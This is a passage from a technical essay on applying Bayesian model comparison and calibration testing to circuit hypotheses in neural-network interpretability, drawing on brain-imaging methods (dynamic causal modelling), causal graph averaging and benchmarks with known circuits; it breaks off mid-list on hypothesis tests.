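Mechanistic interpretability seems closest to the M-complete case. The true model is the network itself, which anyone with the weights can run under any intervention, but it isn't on the list of hypotheses because 124 million weights are not an explanation. This favors stacking, because *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that in the M-complete case, stacking's predictions approach the best a Bayesian could make as the data grow. The proof doesn't extend to the M-open case, where the convergence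 it relies on is undefined.

A posterior over simplified candidates can still identify the best surrogate in Méloux and colleagues' sense, but a researcher should report both how probable that surrogate is and how well it predicts.

### Why accuracy can't rank the candidates

If accuracy were the only criterion, the trivial model would always rank first, because it predicts the result of swapping everything relevant about an input, which is the same as running the network on the other input. Pîslar and colleagues avoid this by reporting strength alongside accuracy, but they leave the reader to decide how much accuracy to give up for more strength.

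A likelihood can supply one if every candidate has to predict the same interventions. The trivial model doesn't predict the result of swapping only the coordinates found for X + Y, so it might give each of the 28 possible sums, from 3 to 30, a probability of 1/28. Suppose the X + Y candidate gives its predicted sum a probability of 0.7, spreads the rest evenly over the other 27, and is right in seven of ten swaps. The Bayes factor in its favour over the trivial model is about 33 million, even though it was wrong in three swaps.

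Flexible alignments are a harder problem. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the alignment, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task perfectly. They assume that the set of inputs is countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable and can still lead to every output, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables. An unlimited alignment can then identify both inputs from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and insert activations that produce that output, so the researcher attributes to the network a computation that the alignment performs.

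Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that such alignments can be learned. They used a reversible neural network as the alignment and tested an algorithm for the name-completion task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm fitted almost perfectly even when the models' weights were random. When they used rotations instead, accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. They think this intuitively favours linear alignments but say they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument.

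### Averaging over alignments

A Bayesian can penalise flexibility without banning it. The usual search finds the best alignment for each hypothesis and reports its accuracy. The marginal likelihood instead averages over all the alignments φ that the hypothesis allows:

p(D | h) = ∫ p(D | h, φ) p(φ | h) dφ

As an invented example, suppose the data are 20 yes-or-no swap results. Hypothesis A allows 100 alignments, of which one predicts all 20 results correctly and the others do no better than coin tosses. Hypothesis B allows 2²⁰ alignments (about a million), one for every possible pattern of results. Each hypothesis has a perfect alignment, so their best scores are equal. With equal priors over the alignments within each hypothesis, the marginal likelihood is about 1/100 for A and 1/1,000,000 for B, which gives a Bayes factor of roughly 10,500 in favour of A. B would have had the same marginal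 likelihood whatever the results were, so its perfect fit is not evidence for it.

The closest precedent comes from probing, in which researchers train a small model, or probe, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's activations. Powerful probes raise the same worry as flexible alignments, and some earlier studies found that random activations did as well as trained ones. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2021) compared probes by an approximate marginal likelihood on 28 tasks. Random activations never scored higher than trained ones. The highest-scoring probe was sometimes linear and sometimes non-linear, so the method didn't need a fixed rule about which kind to allow.

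Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, an alignment has to predict what happens when they change, so testing each alignment in the average means running the rest of the network on many swaps. Choosing 256 directions out of 4,608 takes about 1.1 million numbers, and almost any random choice predicts badly, so simple sampling would miss the few alignments that contribute most to the average. A common shortcut is to measure how sharply the fit falls off around the best alignment, but this can mislead when many separate alignments fit equally well, as they did in the small logic networks. No one yet has a way to compute this average reliably with little compute.

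It also depends heavily on the prior over alignments. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues note that if one parameter's prior is already much wider than the data require, making it ten times wider divides the marginal likelihood by about ten. With a million parameters, such choices could outweigh any result. A uniform prior is a natural default for rotations, but non-linear maps have no obvious equivalent. There is some reason to favour linear maps in advance. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks trained on special tasks, but there was no known example of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

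Testing an alignment on new inputs is an easier check. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested a flexible alignment on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. This test exposes alignments that have memorised their training examples, but other false alignments pass it.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, built an example from a rule that English doesn't have, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They found an alignment for this rule in Pythia-1B that worked on held-out sentences. One direction in the activations separates the sentences by gender, and another pushes the verb towards singular or plural. A coordinate that runs diagonally between them reflects the gender of one sentence and, when swapped into another, changes the verb, even though the network doesn't normally connect gender to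 verb number.

The same thing can happen with a plausible hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a researcher might expect it to store whether the units digits produce a carry. Rotations had failed to locate such a variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also let the alignment stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, and the resulting variable controlled the tens digit as the carry hypothesis predicts. This added only four numbers to the alignment, so a marginal likelihood might barely penalise it. The evidence against the hypothesis came from ablating both coordinates, which reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although a backup elsewhere in the network could have hidden part of the damage.

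## Model averaging over connection hypotheses in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have used Bayes' rule to compare hypotheses about mechanisms since 2003, when they introduced dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which compares rival accounts of how a few brain regions influence one another. In *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1*, Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues (2019) call DCM the predominant method for inferring such influences from brain images, though their group includes one of its inventors. DCM has an explicit prior, a likelihood and a posterior, and researchers often average over the models. They rarely intervene on the regions themselves, and usually change only what the person in the scanner sees or hears.

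### From connections to a likelihood

Functional MRI (fMRI) doesn't measure neural activity directly. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which typically peak four to six seconds later. DCM therefore models the neurons and the blood separately. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging*, a 2019 review, gives the standard equation for the neurons:

dz/dt = (A + Σ uⱼBⱼ) z + Cu

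Here z lists the activity of each region and u lists the experimental inputs, such as whether a sound is playing. A holds the influences between regions, Bⱼ describes how input j changes those influences, and C describes which regions the inputs reach directly. A second set of equations converts each region's activity into the expected scanner signal, and the model adds Gaussian noise. Each hypothesis m specifies which entries of A, B and C can be nonzero. Given the strengths θ of these connections, the model assigns a probability to every possible recording y.

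The strengths are unknown, so the researcher needs the marginal likelihood, which averages over them and which neuroscientists call the model evidence. It is too hard to compute exactly. The usual approximation, the free energy F, satisfies

ln p(y | m) = F(m) + KL(q ‖ p(θ | y, m))

where q is an approximate posterior over the strengths. A KL divergence is never negative, so F is at most the log evidence, and adjusting q to raise F brings the two closer together. The approximation can still distort a comparison. If F falls short by 3 more for one model than for another, their Bayes factor is wrong by a factor of about 20.

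F also equals the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence of q from the prior, so a connection adds no penalty if the data leave the distribution over its strength at the prior. Simpler criteria apply a fixed penalty per connection. Penny, Stephan and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models*, reanalysed a dataset to which an earlier study had applied the simpler criteria. The ten best models averaged 2.4 connections that changed with the stimulus in the earlier study, and 4.5 when Penny and colleagues used F. They attribute the difference to a bias towards simple models in the older criteria, but no one knew the true connections in these brains.

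### When people may use different models

Most studies scan several people. If the same model holds for every subject, the researcher can multiply the Bayes factors from all of them, but one unusual subject can then decide the result. Suppose the data from each of 11 subjects favour model 1 by 3 to 1, and the data from a twelfth favour model 2 by a million to 1. The product favours model 2 by about 5.6 to 1.

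*Bayesian model selection for group studies* (Stephan, Penny and colleagues, 2009) instead treats each subject as a random draw from a population in which an unknown share of people use each model, and computes a posterior over these shares. In the invented example, with an even prior, the expected share for model 1 is 0.79. The probability that model 1 is the more common model, called its exceedance probability, is 0.96. On real and simulated data, this method was considerably more robust to outliers than multiplying Bayes factors.

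The remedy resembles adding an unknown share to the hypotheses for the addition network, except that the share is of people rather than inputs. It also distinguishes the share, a fact about the population, from the exceedance probability, a degree of belief.

However, the ranking can depend on which models are compared. Penny and colleagues give an example in which model 1 is best for 7 of 17 subjects and model 2 is best for the other 10. If the researcher adds model 3, which is similar to model 2, it may be best for four of those ten. Model 1 then ranks first with seven subjects, against six for model 2 and four for model 3, even though the best model for ten subjects still has the features that models 2 and 3 share.

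Penny and colleagues therefore compare families of models, giving each family the same prior probability, as one would for groups of equivalent circuits. Models 2 and 3 together then have ten subjects again. A researcher can divide the same list differently for each question, for example by where the input enters or by which connections change.

### An analysis with 448 models

The reanalysed scans came from people listening to speech, played either normally or backwards. Penny and colleagues modelled three regions that process language: P and A, at the back and front of a groove in the left temporal lobe, and F, in the frontal lobe. Sound could enter one or more of the regions, which gives seven options. Intelligible speech could change any of the six connections between them, which gives 64 patterns, so there were 448 models.

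| Where sound enters | Posterior if everyone uses the same model | Expected share of people | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| A only | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| F only | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Two or three regions | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

If everyone uses the same model, the odds of P over A are about 100 billion to 1. If the model can differ between people, P is still the best guess, but its exceedance probability is only 0.78 and the expected share of people who use it is below one half. Both analyses use the same scans, so nearly all of the apparent certainty came from assuming that everyone uses the same model.

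Penny and colleagues then took the 64 models in which sound enters only P, and asked whether intelligible speech mainly changes forward connections (from P towards F) or backward ones. Assuming one model for everyone, the posterior probability was 0.64 for mainly forward, 0.29 for an equal number of each and 0.07 for mainly backward. Each family of models had the same total prior, so models in smaller families started with higher priors. By hand count, 22 patterns are mainly forward and only one, which forms its own family, has no changes. That pattern therefore started with 22 times the prior of any mainly forward pattern, but its posterior probability was still almost zero.

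No single model stood out, and 16 of the 64 were close enough to the best to include in an average. In this average, intelligible speech strengthened only the connections from P to A and from P to F. The averaged distribution for each connection has a spike at zero, whose height is the total probability of the models in which speech doesn't change that connection. One minus this height is the connection's posterior inclusion probability. Penny and colleagues used model averaging to average connection strengths, which differs from using it to predict what would happen if someone disabled a region.

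### The dispute over model selection

In 2012 Lohmann and three colleagues criticized DCM, objecting that there are too many possible models to search and that researchers had not properly validated the chosen models. They also questioned whether the selection procedure was valid. A winning model can still fit the data badly. Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan (2013) replied in *Model selection and gobbledygook*, and Breakspear wrote a separate commentary. Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues (2013) answered both in *Response to commentaries on our paper*.

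A model can have a high posterior even if it explains little of the data. Suppose a scan has 300 independent measurements, and two equally complex models explain 5% and 2% of the variance. With Gaussian noise, their best fits differ in log-likelihood by 150 × ln(0.98/0.95), or about 4.7, so the odds are about 106 to 1 in favor of the better model. Its posterior is 0.99 even though it leaves 95% of the variance unexplained. If ten subjects give the same result and the researcher multiplies their Bayes factors, the odds are about 10²⁰ to 1.

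DCM's developers had already written, in *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* (Stephan, Penny and colleagues, 2010), that models are never true and that researchers must justify their list of models beforehand. Penny and colleagues similarly say that the aim is to find the most useful model on a list, balancing accuracy against complexity. This is a good answer to anyone who reads a posterior of 0.99 as the probability that a model is true, but it leaves open whether the model explains 5% of the data or 80%.

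The objection about the number of models is harder to dismiss. According to *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI*, a 2010 study of whether DCM results are reproducible, a network of four regions has about 10¹⁰ possible models. Studies typically compared 2 to 15 of them, and this one compared 48, or about one in 200 million. Leaving a model out in effect gives it a prior of zero. Knowledge of anatomy can justify many of these exclusions, but probably not all.

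Some of the developers had a technical answer. *Network discovery with DCM* (Friston, Li and colleagues, 2011) describes a way to search large sets of models, and *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models* (Rosa, Friston and Penny, 2012) fits only the largest model in a set. Every smaller model is the largest one with some connections set to zero, so its evidence can be approximated without fitting it. In the simplest case, the Bayes factor against a connection is the posterior density of its strength at zero divided by the prior density at zero. As an invented example, if the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior is a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, the ratio is 0.54. The data then favour keeping the connection, but by less than 2 to 1.

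Rosa and colleagues found that the method agreed well with the usual free energy and took far less computing time. This largely answers the complaint about counting, provided that the researcher has chosen the right regions. The search covers only the largest model and smaller versions of it, so it can't find a model with a region that the researcher left out.

In a discussion among imaging researchers that Poldrack (2013) posted on a blog, one participant thought Lohmann and colleagues had explained many of the problems well and was unimpressed by the reply. The participant considered the theory behind DCM mostly reasonable, and objected more to people who run the software without understanding it.

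### Tests with known connections

The best evidence on whether DCM finds real influences comes from brains where researchers know the answer by other means. David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, scanned six rats from a strain bred to have frequent seizures. Earlier electrical recordings had shown that these seizures start in one part of the cortex and spread to the thalamus and the striatum, two deeper structures. David and colleagues compared models that differed in which of the three regions was the source.

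The models with the source in the cortex had the most evidence as a group. In two of the rats, the best single model put the source in the striatum. Its lead was too small to matter in one of these rats, and in the other the error disappeared when David and colleagues averaged over each class of models. Penny and colleagues claim this benefit for families. The result for individual models across rats was less robust, since one model came first mainly because of its high score in a single rat.

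David and colleagues then recorded from electrodes inside the brains of rats of the same strain. On average, the electrical spike peaked in the cortex 5.5 milliseconds before the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the striatum, though in one of five rats the thalamus peaked slightly before the cortex.

The right answer came from a good model of how the blood response shapes the scans, not only from Bayesian model comparison. David and colleagues also applied Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another. On the raw scans, it wrongly identified the striatum as the source, because the blood response was much slower in the cortex than elsewhere and made the true source appear to lag. When they first estimated the neural activity behind the signals, Granger causality correctly identified the cortex.

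Researchers can also control the source themselves by genetically modifying neurons to respond to light, then using light to activate them. *Connecting the dots between cell populations, whole-brain activity, and behavior*, a 2022 review, describes a study in which researchers activated two types of neuron in the striatum during fMRI. The strongest connections in the DCM matched the stimulated pathways. Both tests are encouraging, but they involve strong signals and few regions, and neither shows how often a family with a posterior of 0.8 is correct.

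### Averaging over causal graphs

A related field tries to learn which variables affect which without a detailed model of the system. Its hypotheses are directed graphs, and observation alone often can't distinguish them. If X and Y rise and fall together, X may cause Y or Y may cause X. Suppose these two graphs are equally probable, and raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.6 under the first and has no effect on Y under the second. The averaged prediction is a rise of 0.3, which neither graph predicts, but the full distribution correctly has peaks at 0 and 0.6. One experiment that changes X would usually show which graph is right.

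Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, predict such experiments by averaging over a posterior on graphs:

p(y | do(x), D) = Σ p(y | do(x), G, D) p(G | D)

The sum runs over all graphs G, and do(x) means that someone sets X to x. With ten variables there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs without loops, so computing the sum directly is infeasible. Dhir and colleagues generate artificial datasets from random graphs, simulate interventions on them, and train a transformer to produce the averaged prediction directly from a dataset. The prior is therefore the distribution of graphs and functions in the training data. The transformer's predictions converged to the exact answer where one was available, and it outperformed a range of other methods, some of them Bayesian. Dhir and colleagues assume that no unmeasured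 variable affects two measured ones.

Other methods represent the posterior over graphs explicitly. *SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) gives each edge its own prior, assumes Gaussian noise in the likelihood, and lets the posterior for one edge depend on the others. This dependence matters when either of two edges would explain the data.

These two methods learn from observations. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) comes closer to the full programme because its system chooses its own interventions. The system keeps a weighted list of candidate models, runs the experiment predicted to separate them best, updates the weights with Bayes' rule and averages the models' predictions. When predictions fail, it prompts a language model for new candidates, so the true model need not be on the list at the start.

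In one set of tests, the system has to find the law that governs the speed of a simulated chemical reaction. Murphy reports three examples after 15 experiments, where an error below 0.05 counts as a pass. On a standard law, the system's error was 0.002, compared with 0.011 for a rival method. On a more complicated law, its error was 0.033 and the rival's was 0.750. On a third law, the system failed with an error of 0.115, while the rival passed with 0.018. The system chose a curve that levels off, but the true curve keeps rising.

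The second example is a warning for interpretability. The system's formula passed even though it multiplied the true law by three factors that don't belong. Murphy scores predictions of new experiments rather than recovery of the mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict nearly the same results.

### From brains to artificial networks

Some of the hardest problems in DCM don't arise in an artificial network. Researchers can record every activation exactly, so they need no model of blood flow, and no unmeasured region can affect two others. They also know the direction of every connection. They can easily replace any activation and run the network again, rather than having to infer a cause from seizures.

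The number of components is a much bigger problem. Penny and colleagues' six connections gave 64 patterns, while the number of subsets of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges has 9,781 digits. Rosa and colleagues' shortcut can't be applied directly either, because it starts from a posterior over unknown connection strengths. In a trained network the strengths are known, and the uncertainty is about which simplified description is adequate.

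The other big difference is noise. A scanner's measurements vary even when the brain does the same thing, which helps to justify DCM's Gaussian likelihood. In practice, the noise term also includes the model's errors, so the likelihood is less well justified than it seems. A deterministic network has no measurement noise, so the likelihood for a model of it depends entirely on how large the researcher expects the model's errors to be.

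The group methods transfer more easily, with prompt templates in place of people. Multiplying the Bayes factors from 12 templates assumes that the same circuit handles all of them, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this is often false. A researcher could instead estimate the share of templates that each circuit handles, so that one strange template would no longer decide the result. The same approach would suit networks trained from different random seeds, only some of which develop an induction head.

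Families would help with questions that don't require a complete circuit. For the name-completion task, a researcher could divide the candidate circuits by whether the backup heads contribute while the main heads are working. Thousands of circuits might remain possible, but nearly all of the posterior could be in one family, which would answer the question provided the candidates predict different results for at least some of the ablations.

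## Testing calibration on networks with known circuits

Measuring calibration takes many more cases with a known mechanism than the few rats used to test dynamic causal modelling. Interpretability researchers can produce such cases by building networks that carry out a chosen algorithm. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a calibration test of posterior probabilities over circuits. But suitable networks exist, other fields have run similar tests, and experiments with faithfulness scores give reasons to expect overconfidence.

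*CalArena* (2026), a benchmark for methods that correct a classifier's probabilities, defines calibration as

P(Y = 1 | f = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1

where f is the stated probability of a claim, and Y is 1 if the claim is true. A method can be wrong in both directions at once, for example if only 50% of the claims it puts at 0.6 are true, but 99% of those it puts at 0.9. Top-class calibration applies the definition only to the most probable hypothesis, which is enough for a researcher who will adopt that one and ignore the rest. Model averaging uses every weight, so it needs full calibration, which covers the probabilities of all the hypotheses together.

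### Networks built from programs

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, into transformer weights. Researchers then know which components carry out each step, but the weights look unlike those of an ordinary trained network. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with more realistic weights, made by training new networks to carry out the compiled programs' computations in the same circuits. This training doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reports applying it to 30 further cases, of which only 8 passed the paper's check.

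Tan and colleagues come close to producing posterior inclusion probabilities. They trained a graph neural network on transformers with known circuits to estimate whether each edge belongs to the circuit. The mix of circuits in the training set acts as a prior, and the training loss is lowest when the estimates match the true frequencies. On 16 other cases the median AUROC was 0.946, meaning roughly that an edge from the circuit scored higher than an edge from outside it 94.6% of the time. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged. The result therefore doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated, such as whether 80% of the edges scored at 0.8 belong to the circuit.

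Known circuits also show what kinds of mistakes a search makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three search methods on 16 InterpBench cases. Missing edges account for 72% to 81% of their errors, and spurious edges for the rest. In 11 of the cases, each method made the same number of errors in all three runs, so variation between runs would not have revealed those errors. A posterior restricted to the circuits these searches return would give the missing edges too little probability.

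### Running the test

The researcher chooses a prior, such as one that favours short RASP programs, then draws several hundred programs from it and builds a network from each. A procedure with no access to the programs runs a fixed set of interventions on each network and computes a posterior over hypotheses about its mechanism. The researcher then groups claims about the networks by the probability the posterior gives them and counts how many in each group are true.

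Drawing the programs from the prior makes the result easier to interpret. Among draws that produce the same data D, the share with mechanism h is by definition p(h | D), so an exact posterior with the right prior and likelihood is always calibrated. Simulations of evolutionary trees in *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics* support this. The average posterior accurately predicted the share of correct inferences when the prior matched the simulation conditions, but vague priors could make the two differ.

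In a test on circuits, the prior would be right by construction, but the intervention results would come from real networks rather than from the assumed likelihood. Any miscalibration beyond chance would therefore indicate a problem with the likelihood or an error in the computation. This is useful because the likelihood is the part researchers find hardest to justify. The test could show, for example, whether an assumed error rate of 10% is too low. InterpBench's existing programs are not suitable for this test because its makers didn't draw them from such a prior.

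The results might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Stated probability | Claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |

This method is well calibrated at 0.10 and overconfident everywhere else. At 0.95 it is wrong four times as often as it should be.

Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. Someone who gave all 1,000 claims a probability of 0.37, the overall share of true ones, would be perfectly calibrated and would have learned nothing about any particular claim. A proper score avoids this, because its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one, and it also rewards telling true claims from false ones. The Brier score is the average of (p − Y)², and lower is better. If claims of a certain kind are true with frequency q, the expected score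 for stating p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. The method in the table scores 0.17. It would have scored 0.16 if it had stated the observed shares, whereas a constant 0.37 scores 0.23. The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to what turned out to be true, punishes misplaced certainty more. A false claim stated at 0.99 costs 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic one.

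A table like this can also look more precise than it is, because claims about edges in the same network tend to be right or wrong together, and so do results from prompts with the same template. The amount of evidence therefore depends more on the number of networks than on the number of edges.

### Calibration tests in other fields

*Joint Neural Posterior Estimation and Model Selection for Chemical Reaction Networks* (2026) runs almost the same test in chemistry. It trains a neural network to give posterior probabilities for three reaction mechanisms and checks them on 3,000 test trajectories. The stated probabilities differ from the observed accuracy by less than 1% on average. The method assumes that one mechanism produced each trajectory, although the paper notes that several pathways often operate at once in real reactions. Good calibration on single mechanisms doesn't show how the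 method would handle such a mixture. Similarly, good calibration on neural networks that each use one algorithm wouldn't show how a method would handle a network that uses different algorithms for different inputs.

*Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) tests posterior inclusion probabilities for edges on data simulated from 12 random graphs with 25 nodes. Of the edges given a probability below 0.2, 1.8% were real. Edges above 0.8 had an average probability of 0.99, but only 93.6% were real, so errors were about six times as common as the probabilities implied. Edges between 0.2 and 0.4 had an average probability of 0.28, but only 6.7% were real, though this group had just a few dozen edges. Nearly 98% of all possible edges were in the lowest group. In a language model, an even larger share of possible edges would be absent from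 the circuit and easy to rule out, so a good average score could hide poor calibration on the edges that matter to researchers.

A method can also pass a calibration test even when its model is wrong for the real data. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* simulates data from a fitted model and checks whether the analysis recovers the values used in the simulation as often as it should. For a horsefly dataset, all the parameters were well calibrated, but trees simulated from the fitted model differed slightly in shape from those inferred from the real data, which suggests that the model was misspecified. Calibration on InterpBench would likewise be weak evidence about GPT-2 small if, for instance, the InterpBench networks had no backup heads.

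### Whether faithfulness favours the better circuit

A faithfulness score is the most readily available basis for a likelihood, but the worse of two equally sized circuits can get the better score. Geng and colleagues tested four published circuits in language models, including those for completing names and ranges of years, and ten known circuits in InterpBench networks. They altered each circuit by replacing between one component and 75% of its components with others from outside it. They scored each circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured its behaviour on 100 other prompts, in most tasks by how often it gave the full model's answer. A misranking is a pair in which the circuit that behaves worse gets the better score.

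Even when both measurements used resample ablation, the score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits in the language models and 0.7% to 16.3% in the InterpBench networks. For the misranked pairs, the median loss from following the score was 1 percentage point in the language models and half a point in InterpBench, and with 100 test prompts some of that could be noise. Noise can't explain the median loss with zero ablation, which was about 14 points in both groups. In one InterpBench network, the score with zero ablation misranked the known circuit and an edited one in 72% of comparisons. In those cases the higher-ranked circuit was on average 61 points worse, although the known circuit matched the network's answers 99.9% of the time.

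Geng and colleagues also compared circuits returned by four automatic search methods. The table gives the misranking rates and the limit each places on the evidence a ranking can provide. If a score misranks a share r of pairs, learning only which of two circuits scored higher gives a Bayes factor of at most (1 − r)/r in favour of the higher-scoring circuit being better.

| Ablation | Misranked, language models | Largest Bayes factor | Misranked, InterpBench | Largest Bayes factor |
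|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 18.0% | 4.6 | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| Mean | 27.6% | 2.6 | 12.0% | 7.3 |
| Zero | 41.2% | 1.4 | 28.9% | 2.5 |

This calculation gives the same weight to large and small differences in score, although large ones should count for more. Still, a Bayes factor of 4.6 is a more realistic starting point than the factors in the millions that come from multiplying results over prompts.

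Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion, and they think it leads to higher scores for circuits that happen to work well with the replacement values. To test this, they took 100 misrankings that persisted on new prompts and looked for signals from the intact model that would reverse the ranking when restored. They succeeded in 96 cases, including 49 of the 50 that used resample ablation. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. The search could try up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to work, so the experiment shows that context can cause these errors, but not that restoring signals usually corrects them. The experiment also relied on knowing which circuit was better.

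A circuit can match a network's behaviour without being the true circuit. EAP-IG, a search method that estimates edge effects from gradients, returned 25 to 30 distinct circuits of the same size as the known circuit for each of ten InterpBench networks. At most one circuit per network could be the known one, but their average agreement with the network was at least as high as the known circuit's in all ten cases, and was 100.00% in seven. A score that ranked circuits perfectly by behaviour would therefore often fail to put the true circuit first. A researcher testing calibration would have to decide in advance whether a circuit that differs from the known one by an interchangeable edge counts as false, or test claims about groups of equivalent circuits instead.

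### How more data can make the error worse

Random noise in a score averages out over many prompts, but context distortion can favour the same circuit on all of them. Suppose the worse of two circuits has an average KL divergence of 0.20 under ablation and the better one has 0.22 (invented figures). In a Gibbs posterior with η = 1 and equal priors, the odds in favour of the worse circuit after n prompts are e^(0.02n), which is about 7 to 1 for 100 prompts and 22,000 to 1 for 500.

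Adding other faithfulness measures may not help, because they can share the error. Geng and colleagues also measured faithfulness by the difference between the model's scores for right and wrong answers, and by the difference between their probabilities. Among the circuits that the search methods returned, all three measures ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of comparisons in language models and 6.7% in InterpBench. Someone who treated the measures as independent evidence and multiplied their Bayes factors would be especially confident in the worse circuit in these cases. The problem grows with the number of candidates, since the circuit that ranks highest is likely to be one whose measured faithfulness was raised by distortion.

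A likelihood with an error term shared by all prompts under the same ablation would limit this confidence. A calibration test could show how large that term needs to be.

### When every hypothesis is slightly wrong

The calibration test described so far assumes that the true program is on the researcher's list. For a language model, every circuit on the list is probably an approximation, and the posterior can then concentrate by chance on one of several equally wrong hypotheses. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, worked out how often this happens. They wanted to explain why Bayesian methods often give an evolutionary tree a posterior of nearly 100%, even when changing the assumptions or the sample of species produces a conflicting tree.

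Their simplest example is a fair coin with two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both are equally wrong. After x heads in n tosses, the odds of the 40% hypothesis to the 60% one are

(0.4 / 0.6)^(2x − n)

and in a long series the numbers of heads and tails usually differ by more than a few. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27% of experiments. After a million tosses, this happens in less than 1%. In all the other experiments, one of the two wrong hypotheses has a posterior above 99%, and chance decides which.

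If one hypothesis is closer to the truth, it eventually dominates the posterior, but this can take a lot of data. When Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% hypothesis with 42%, the 60% hypothesis still received over 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of experiments with 1,000 tosses. The problem arises when the hypotheses err in opposite directions. If they are 40% and 42%, which err in the same direction, the 42% hypothesis dominates.

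They found the same pattern with simulated DNA from four species. The analysis assumed that all sites in the DNA evolve at the same rate, which was false in the simulation. The true tree was on the list, but one of its branches was very short, so the wrong trees fitted almost as well.

| DNA sites | Datasets in which a wrong tree had a posterior above 99% |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 16.6% |
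| 100,000 | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

With 10,000 sites, at least one in six claims made with over 99% confidence was false. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 sites made these errors over four times as common.

Two incomplete circuits could behave like the two biased coins. Suppose they make opposite predictions on 100 independent tests, each circuit has a 50% chance of being right on any given test, and the likelihood assumes a 10% error rate. By the binomial distribution, the odds would then favour one circuit by at least 6,561 to 1 in about 76% of experiments. A researcher who ran only one such experiment would usually see a decisive result and could not tell from it that a repeat might favour the other circuit.

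One remedy is to add the missing hypothesis. Yang and Zhu mention this option for trees, but warn that it makes the posterior extremely sensitive to the added hypothesis's prior. Huggins and Miller (2023) propose another remedy, BayesBag, which averages over resampled datasets. A low probability of the data under every hypothesis would also be a warning sign, as in the two-head example. A calibration test should include some networks whose programs are deliberately left off the list, to measure how much a method suffers from this problem.

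### Untrained networks as controls

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to track the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues named their paper after this study and produced a similar result by running BERT, a language model, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The probe's accuracy may be real, since random weights can pass on information about which words a sentence contains, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has a mechanism for judging sentiment.

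An untrained language model can't complete names, so a sound posterior over circuits for that task should put nearly all its probability on "no circuit here does this". This requires including that hypothesis among the candidates and giving it a proper likelihood. Otherwise, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the circuits, however badly they fit. Faithfulness scores are particularly unreliable here because they divide by the performance gap between the full network and the fully ablated one. In an untrained network this gap is close to zero, so small fluctuations can produce very large scores.

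Some of the random logic networks described earlier happened to compute a gate, so finding a circuit in one of those isn't an error. A random network is a useful control only when the researcher has checked that it lacks the behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues use a hypothesis test to compare a finding in the trained network with findings from the same method on copies with random weights. For probing, this eliminated some false discoveries and greatly reduced the apparent effects. A Bayesian could use the same runs to estimate a Bayes factor. Suppose a method gives some circuit a posterior above 0.9 in 80% of networks that contain a circuit and in 5% of random networks. A posterior above 0.9 would then favour the existence of a circuit by 16 to 1. But it wouldn't show which circuit is right, and Méloux and colleagues call passing this kind of control a very low bar.

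### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

Some researchers avoid priors altogether. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests for a circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
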